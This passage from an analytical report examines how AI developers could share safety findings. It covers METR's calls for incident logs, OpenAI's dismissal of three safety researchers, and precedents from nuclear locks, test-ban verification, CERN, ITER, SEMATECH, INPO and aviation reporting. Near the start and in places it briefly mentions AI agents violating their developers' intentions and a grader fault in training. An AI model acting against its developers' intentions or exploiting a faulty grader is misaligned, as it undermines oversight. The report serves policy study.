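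Anthropic encouraged other developers to carry out similar reviews. METR wants companies to go further, keeping systematic logs of incidents in which agents clearly violate their developers' intentions and investigating the most serious ones more deeply. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. Such logs would make it possible to measure whether a warning from one company led to fewer incidents at the others.

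### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff: Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report. The company called the matter a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) adds that OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct by the three, but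 didn't disclose the specific reasons or link them to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

The researchers dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI gave its reason only verbally, citing how Korbak had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. Wang says OpenAI cited access to an executive's email. By Wang's account, the company had granted the access for recruiting and failed to remove it when asked, and Wang opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

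In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, the three deny leaking the story about Astra to The Information. They say that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent, that OpenAI was still writing its rules during it, and that Korbak tried to follow the rules in place at the time. They also say that Balesni removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them with other companies.

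Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence and the researchers say they never had a chance to answer some of the allegations. Whatever the facts, OpenAI has a reasonable interest in controlling what its staff pass on. A company that lets outside investigators read its models' raw reasoning will probably share less if it can't trust its own staff to stay within what it agreed to share. But if the rules were as unclear as the three researchers describe, a careful employee could break them while doing what the job required.

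The effect on other employees doesn't depend on who is right. The three worry that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak, and that OpenAI could use the case to end its work with METR or restrict outside auditors. They ask the company to keep its promise to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, and to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concludes more broadly that AI companies alone still decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

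Written rules would help both OpenAI and its staff. They could list what an employee may tell an evaluator without asking, what needs approval, and who can give that approval within a day. Technical staff at competing companies need similar guidance, because an engineer who finds something like the grader fault and isn't sure whether a warning is allowed will usually say nothing. The dismissals also removed the person who coordinated OpenAI's part in the talks on keeping models monitorable, so those talks now depend on someone else at the company being willing to take over.

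## What earlier shared scientific efforts achieved

Companies and governments have shared AI safety findings for only a few years, but weapons laboratories, physicists, chipmakers, nuclear operators and airlines have shared sensitive or expensive knowledge for much longer. They had to settle who would pay, what each participant could keep secret, and what would happen to participants that didn't do their part.

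### Locks for a rival's weapons

In the early 1960s the United States kept nuclear weapons in several allied countries, and officials worried that somebody might use one without the president's authorization. Engineers developed permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from arming a weapon without a code. In 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered them for American weapons in Europe.

An unauthorised Soviet launch would have been just as dangerous to Americans. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, mentioned the locks on American nuclear weapons in a public speech. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the United States shared basic lock designs with the Soviet Union because both sides would gain from preventing an accident. They add that the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about weapons. The Americans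 kept their codes and warhead designs secret, and lost almost nothing by sharing.

In his 2024 study *Keep Your Enemies Safer*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding asks why the United States helped the Soviet Union in this way but was more reluctant with other countries. Part of the answer is that the device was so simple that Soviet engineers, once they knew the idea, could build their own version without American help. Later locks had to work with the rest of the weapon's design. To help another country fit one, American experts might have to learn how its weapons worked and teach skills that engineers acquire through practice and can't easily write down. Few governments allow that until their scientists have built trust with the other country's scientists.

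China asked the United States for help with locks for its nuclear weapons in the 1990s, and the United States refused. The United States offered Pakistan help with nuclear security after the attacks of September 2001, but Pakistani officials reportedly feared that American locks would contain a hidden way to disable their weapons.

The Soviet Union fitted locks to its weapons, though it is hard to tell how much the American information contributed. Locks could even have increased one risk, since a government that trusts them may be more willing to station weapons near a border.

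A warning about the grader fault is like an early lock, because any developer that hears it can design its own check. The repaired training method is more like a later lock, because an engineer has to understand the whole training system to install it.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) is more cautious, warning that helping China make its AI safer could also advance Chinese capabilities. It suggests that it may be safer to avoid technical matters and cooperate on risk-management protocols or incident reporting. But the lock was also technical, and it was safe to share because it was simple and did not make a bomb more powerful. Some AI safety findings are also simple and do not make AI more capable.

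### Measuring each other's explosions

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Both governments said they were complying, but the US Senate didn't approve the treaty until 1990. The stated reason for much of the delay was doubt that the United States could measure Soviet tests accurately.

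They measured the tests from abroad, by the shaking of the ground. In *The Politics of Verification* (1993), van der Vink and Paine explain the method. Analysts average the readings of many seismic stations into a magnitude, *M*, and then find the explosion's power in kilotons, *q*, from

$$M = A + B \log q + \text{correction}$$

The constants *A* and *B* came from American tests in Nevada and French ones in the Sahara. In both places hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the wave, while the rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan lets more of it through. Without a correction, the formula overestimates the size of Soviet tests. When the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device in Alaska, where the rock also transmits waves well, the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons.

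In 1977 the US Air Force's scientific advisers accepted that a correction was necessary, but chose one about half as large as the data suggested because they didn't want to underestimate the size of Soviet tests. Throughout the 1980s the American government accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. With the best correction, a few tests still appeared to exceed the limit, but ordinary measurement error could explain the excess.

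The Reagan administration preferred a different method, called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The explosion's shock wave crushes the cable, and how quickly the cable shortens over a few thousandths of a second shows how fast the wave is spreading. Analysts estimate the bomb's power from the wave's speed and the properties of the rock. The method requires access to the site, and it requires knowing the bomb's exact position because an error of one metre can change the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

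The United States wanted to use the cable, while the Soviet Union wanted seismic measurements. In December 1987 they agreed to try either method at each other's test sites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*. A 1988 White House statement in the Reagan Library shows that the United States wanted to persuade the Soviet Union to accept routine use of the cable.

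The two governments paid for this Joint Verification Experiment, and specialists from their nuclear weapons laboratories carried it out. They measured an explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and another in Kazakhstan on 14 September. Each country let the other's scientists into one of its most secret sites but didn't have to reveal how its bomb worked, because the cable was outside the bomb and measured only the shock wave that reached it.

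In Nevada the American cables gave readings of about 155 and 163 kilotons, both above the treaty's limit. American officials said the test was below it, and the news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismic stations had measured 140. These results are compatible, because the cable method's claimed accuracy was only about 30 per cent. For the Soviet explosion, Sykes and Ekstrom estimated 113 kilotons from seismic data in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, very close to the on-site measurements. The seismic method, which American officials had dismissed, therefore did about as well as the cable method they preferred. Two explosions are thin evidence, but van der Vink and Paine add four earlier Soviet ones, for which readings from Norway were also within 30 per cent of the published figures.

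Seismologists could also have improved their accuracy by combining different kinds of wave. If each of *Z* independent methods is accurate to within a factor of *K*, the combined estimate is accurate to within a factor of

$$F = K^{1/\sqrt{Z}}$$

If two methods each give estimates that could be wrong by a factor of 2, combining them reduces the uncertainty to a factor of about 1.6, and combining three such methods reduces it to 1.5. Data centre inspectors could reduce their uncertainty in the same way by combining power readings, network records and staff interviews, provided that the errors are independent.

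The experiment helped both governments agree on new rules for checking tests, which combined seismic monitoring with the cable method. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously in September 1990, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the experiment's success for the treaty's ratification that December. In the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, calls the chance to talk with American nuclear physicists the experiment's main result. American and Russian laboratories went on to work together on the security of Russia's nuclear materials in the 1990s.

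Van der Vink and Paine are much less impressed by the effect on arms control. The cable needs weeks of preparation at a known site, so it can't detect a secret test. They argue that opponents of a complete test ban exaggerated the problems of seismic measurement and promoted the cable partly to stall. A former Pentagon official wrote in 1988 that some in the government saw the method's limitations as "virtues" for this reason. Both men had a stake in the dispute. Van der Vink worked for a seismology consortium, and Paine for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences in 1986 to put seismic stations around the Soviet test site. But their evidence that some officials wanted delay is strong. The private scientists' work at those stations also showed that the Soviet Union would admit foreign instruments, and it did so before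 the governments agreed on their own experiment.

The United States and China could adapt the experiment to AI. Each would run a training job of known size in one of its own data centres while engineers from the other country tried to measure how much computing power the job used. The engineers could use their errors to learn how to correct for different chips, as seismologists had to correct for different rock. The treaty also excused one or two slight, unintentional breaches a year. A similar rule would be sensible for AI checks in which honest results sometimes differ.

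But an experiment with declared jobs would reveal nothing about undeclared ones, and there is no signed limit on AI for it to help verify. The Soviet experiment also took place while relations were improving quickly, whereas relations between the United States and China have damaged technical cooperation. The two countries opened a nuclear security centre near Beijing about ten years ago, but competition has since derailed their official work on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear risks. Experts were still meeting at the centre in July 2026.

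### CERN and ITER

ITER, the international fusion project, is a better guide than CERN to what happens when rivals build something together, although proposals for a central AI laboratory are often named after CERN.

Twelve European states founded CERN in 1954 to build particle accelerators that few of them could have afforded alone. It now has about 25 member states, which pay into a common budget roughly in proportion to their national income. CERN's own staff design and run the accelerators, while universities from around the world build most of the detectors. CERN's founding convention excludes military work and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available. Members had little reason to withhold findings, because discoveries such as the Higgs boson, a particle that CERN's physicists found in 2012, have little commercial value.

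CERN's largest accelerator went well over budget, then broke down nine days after it started in 2008 and needed more than a year of repairs. The member states kept paying, partly because the laboratory had a long record of building machines that worked.

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor being built in southern France, grew out of a 1985 meeting between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. In 2006 the European Union, the United States, Russia, China, India, Japan and South Korea agreed to build it. The EU is paying about 45 per cent of the construction cost and the others about 9 per cent each. They mostly contribute parts instead of money, because each wants its own industry to learn how to make them. All of them can use the knowledge the project produces, but companies can protect some of the know-how they bring to it.

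ITER's members originally expected to start the reactor in 2016 and to spend about €5 billion building it. By 2016, the expected start date was 2025 and the estimated cost was about €20 billion. In 2024, ITER moved the start of research to 2034 and added another €5 billion to the estimate. Bucknall and colleagues note that private fusion companies are now on track to overtake ITER.

ITER is late partly because nobody has built such a machine before, but the way it divides the work among its members has added to the delay. Sections of the reactor's steel vessel arrived with joints too irregular to weld as planned, and cooling pipes cracked from corrosion. If seven members each independently have a 90 per cent chance of delivering a vital part on time, the chance that all seven parts arrive on time is only 48 per cent (0.9⁷).

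The arrangement does have a political advantage, because members that depend on one another's parts can't easily expel anyone. Russia has remained in ITER since invading Ukraine in 2022, whereas CERN ended its cooperation agreement with Russia in 2024.

A joint AI laboratory would probably do better with a common budget and permanent staff, as at CERN, than with parts supplied by seven members, as at ITER. It couldn't easily publish as openly as CERN, because its most useful results might also help someone build a stronger model. ITER's nine-year delay is longer than the time since GPT-3 appeared in 2020, so a similar delay would leave an AI laboratory equipped to study obsolete systems.

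### What chipmakers would and wouldn't share

Fourteen American chipmakers, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, formed the research consortium SEMATECH in 1987 because they were losing business to Japanese companies. The Defense Department paid about half of its annual budget of roughly $200 million. Each member paid 1 per cent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million (Irwin and Klenow, *High-tech R&D subsidies*, 1996), so a company with sales of $50 million paid 2 per cent and one with sales of $5 billion paid 0.3 per cent. Smaller companies complained that they couldn't afford the fee or spare their best engineers. More than half of the 400 technical staff were on loan from members, for between 6 and 30 months.

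SEMATECH's members would not share their chip designs or the manufacturing methods that gave them an advantage, and they continued to compete through their own research. SEMATECH, which neither designed nor sold chips, worked instead on the machines that all of them bought. A more reliable machine for etching circuits could help every member without revealing what any of them made with it. In 1991 SEMATECH spent about $130 million on projects with equipment makers, up from less than $30 million two years earlier. Three members left in 1992 and 1993, complaining that it had strayed from its original aim of developing more advanced manufacturing processes.

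At first SEMATECH also kept its results from outsiders. An equipment maker that developed a machine with SEMATECH's help couldn't sell it to non-members for a year, and only members could license SEMATECH's inventions for the first two years. After protests from non-members and the equipment makers, SEMATECH dropped the one-year ban in 1991, though members could still get new machines six to nine months early.

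According to *Technology Roadmaps for Compound Semiconductors*, most silicon chip makers assumed before the mid-1980s that more than half of their knowledge was proprietary, but later found that they could share more than half of it. They had probably overestimated how much they needed to hide, and an AI company that treats nearly everything about its training as secret could be making the same mistake.

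Irwin and Klenow studied how SEMATECH affected its members' research spending, using data from 1970 to 1993 on 71 American chip companies, six of them members. Members' research spending rose after 1988, from an average of 10.5 to 11.4 per cent of sales, but other companies' spending rose much more, from 7.4 to 11.3 per cent. After allowing for the companies' ages, their usual spending and changes across the industry, they estimated that membership had reduced research spending by about 1.4 per cent of sales. For all members together, that was about $300 million a year, or 9 per cent of the industry's research spending.

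They think the companies saved money by no longer repeating one another's work. If so, members had a good reason to cooperate without a subsidy. Another possible explanation was that SEMATECH committed companies to spend more on research that benefits everybody. That would have justified public money, but it should also have increased spending.

In *SEMATECH Revisited* (2003), Flamm and Wang found substantial errors in how the earlier study reported its results, and problems with its data and statistics. They corrected these and added more companies and years, but their estimates were still very uncertain. They think SEMATECH probably reduced its members' spending somewhat, but they reject the earlier study's conclusion about subsidies, because companies that coordinate research of wide benefit can sometimes spend less on it too. They put more weight on the fact that members continued the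 consortium after federal funding ended in 1996, and paid more than before.

SEMATECH's effect on the industry's recovery is harder to judge. American chipmakers regained ground from Japan, but the dollar had fallen, Japan had signed a trade agreement, and demand was shifting towards the microprocessors that American companies made best.

AI companies have common suppliers too, such as cloud companies and the contractors who build tests. Safer testing software could help all of them, as better etching machines helped chipmakers. For example, the outside testing partner in Anthropic's 2026 incidents might also work for other developers. But if a safety consortium led its members to spend less on research, that would not necessarily be a benefit. Some duplication is worth paying for because two companies that separately test the same safeguard may find different flaws.

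### The nuclear operators' club

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had faced a similar fault 18 months earlier and brought it under control, but no clear warning reached Three Mile Island. That December the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to write standards, inspect plants and pass on lessons. Every company that operated a commercial reactor in the United States joined, and their fees pay for it.

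INPO's main tool is peer review. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers from other companies' plants spends roughly two weeks at a plant, watching people work and asking questions. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5 and shares the grade with the plant's management but not the public. At private meetings, the companies' chief executives also learn how their plants compare.

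Confidentiality makes people more willing to talk to the reviewers. INPO also shares some of its material with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government's reactor regulator. When a campaign group sued to obtain some INPO reports from the NRC, a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the agency could keep them secret. The court reasoned that companies would stop volunteering such information if the government released it.

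Operators also have financial reasons to care about one another's safety, a mutual dependence reflected in the title of the sociologist Joseph Rees's 1994 book about INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*. The industry's mutual insurer considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. If a serious accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the federal Price-Anderson Act requires every reactor operator in the country to contribute. The maximum contribution is well over $100 million per reactor.

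His account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows that a club can need a regulator's order to make a company act. INPO understood the problems with the plant's management well and criticised them for years, with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company a scathing assessment, and the company's top executives left.

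American nuclear plants became much more reliable after 1979. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from several a year per reactor in the early 1980s to fewer than one by the late 1990s. Plants produced under 60 per cent of their maximum output in 1980 and about 90 per cent by the early 2000s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but stricter regulation, more experienced staff and takeovers by better operators also helped, and nobody has convincingly separated their effects. INPO also missed some serious problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid, after years of damage that neither INPO nor the NRC had caught.

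The companies behind the planned AI standards body could copy peer review fairly easily. Engineers from one developer could inspect another's monitoring systems without reading its training code. The incentives would be harder to copy. In the 1980s most nuclear operators were local monopolies, so they lost few customers by helping another plant. AI developers sell to the same customers, and no American regulator has a legal duty to license and inspect them as the NRC does reactors. A developer could also lose far more than a nuclear operator by letting a competitor's engineers look around.

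### Aviation's pooled data

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach pilots at TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, created a reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences, so NASA took over the collection of reports in 1976. NASA had the technical knowledge but no power to punish anyone. The scheme works as follows:

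1. A pilot, controller or other worker describes what went wrong. The reporter's name and contact details go on a separate strip of the form.
2. NASA's analysts read the report and may phone the reporter to ask for details.
3. They send the strip back to the reporter as proof of having filed, and keep no copy.
4. They remove names of people and companies, exact dates and other identifying details, and put the report in a public database. They send out an alert if the danger is urgent.

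The FAA pays for the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The agency generally doesn't penalise people for unintentional rule breaches they report within ten days, though this protection excludes crimes and accidents. People have filed more than two million reports.

In 2007 the FAA and the airlines started a second scheme for data that airlines collect themselves, including recordings of thousands of measurements from ordinary flights. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, holds and analyses the combined data. An airline can compare itself with the industry average but can't see another airline's results, and the FAA has agreed not to use the data to punish anyone. Because dozens of airlines take part, an average reveals little about any one of them. That protection would be much weaker with only four or five frontier developers.

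Government and industry safety experts also formed a joint team in the late 1990s to reduce the risk of death on American commercial flights by 80 per cent in ten years. They reported a fall of 83 per cent. Pooled data helped them choose what to fix, but much of the improvement came from the fixes, such as devices that warn pilots when they are flying towards the ground.

Collecting reports doesn't guarantee that anybody will act on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators then searched existing records and found that helicopters and airliners had come fairly close to each other there more than 15,000 times in just over three years, including 85 times when they came extremely close. OpenAI's missed warning in May 2026 was a smaller example of the same problem.

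An AI version could begin with individual engineers reporting to a neutral body. They would need protection like pilots have, and their employers would have to agree in advance that such reports don't break confidentiality rules.

### Conditions that AI has and lacks

These cases cannot show how often shared efforts succeed. People remember them because they were large, unusual or successful, while proposals that fail early leave few records. If 10 out of 100 attempts succeeded, and historians wrote about 8 of the successes but only 4 of the failures, the success rate among the attempts they covered would be 67 per cent, when the real rate was 10 per cent. The cases are more useful for working out what made sharing possible.

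| Condition | Where it helped | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A danger that every participant fears | Nuclear locks, INPO, aviation | Partly present |
| A subject that participants can separate from their secrets | Nuclear locks, the joint explosions, SEMATECH's machines | Present for many warnings and tests |
| An outside authority behind the club | INPO, aviation | Weak |
| Enough members to hide the source of a report | Aviation | Missing among frontier developers |
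| Technology that changes slowly | INPO, aviation | Missing |

A disaster can persuade competitors to cooperate quickly. INPO opened about nine months after the Three Mile Island accident. The Hugging Face break-in led to inspections, public disclosures and plans for a standards body within a few months, so the AI companies are not obviously slower than the nuclear industry was. But the break-in killed nobody, and the pressure to cooperate may fade before the standards body has members, rules and money.

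Sharing lessons is more useful when a technology changes slowly, because the lessons stay relevant for longer. A reactor can run for 60 years, so a warning about a valve may matter for decades, whereas a warning about one kind of AI training could be out of date within a year. Chips also changed quickly, and SEMATECH coped by spending about 80 per cent of its research money on work that it expected to produce usable results within one to three years, according to *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*. Even that would be slow for AI, so an AI club would need to pass on most warnings in days and spend its research money on problems that are likely to outlast any one model, such as how to check a grader.

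Governments can create some of the missing conditions. A law could protect engineers who report faults, as the FAA protects pilots. It could also make every frontier developer pay part of the cost of a serious accident at any one of them, as the Price-Anderson Act does for reactors. A company that knew about the grader fault and didn't warn its competitors would then lose money if the fault led one of their models to cause such an accident.
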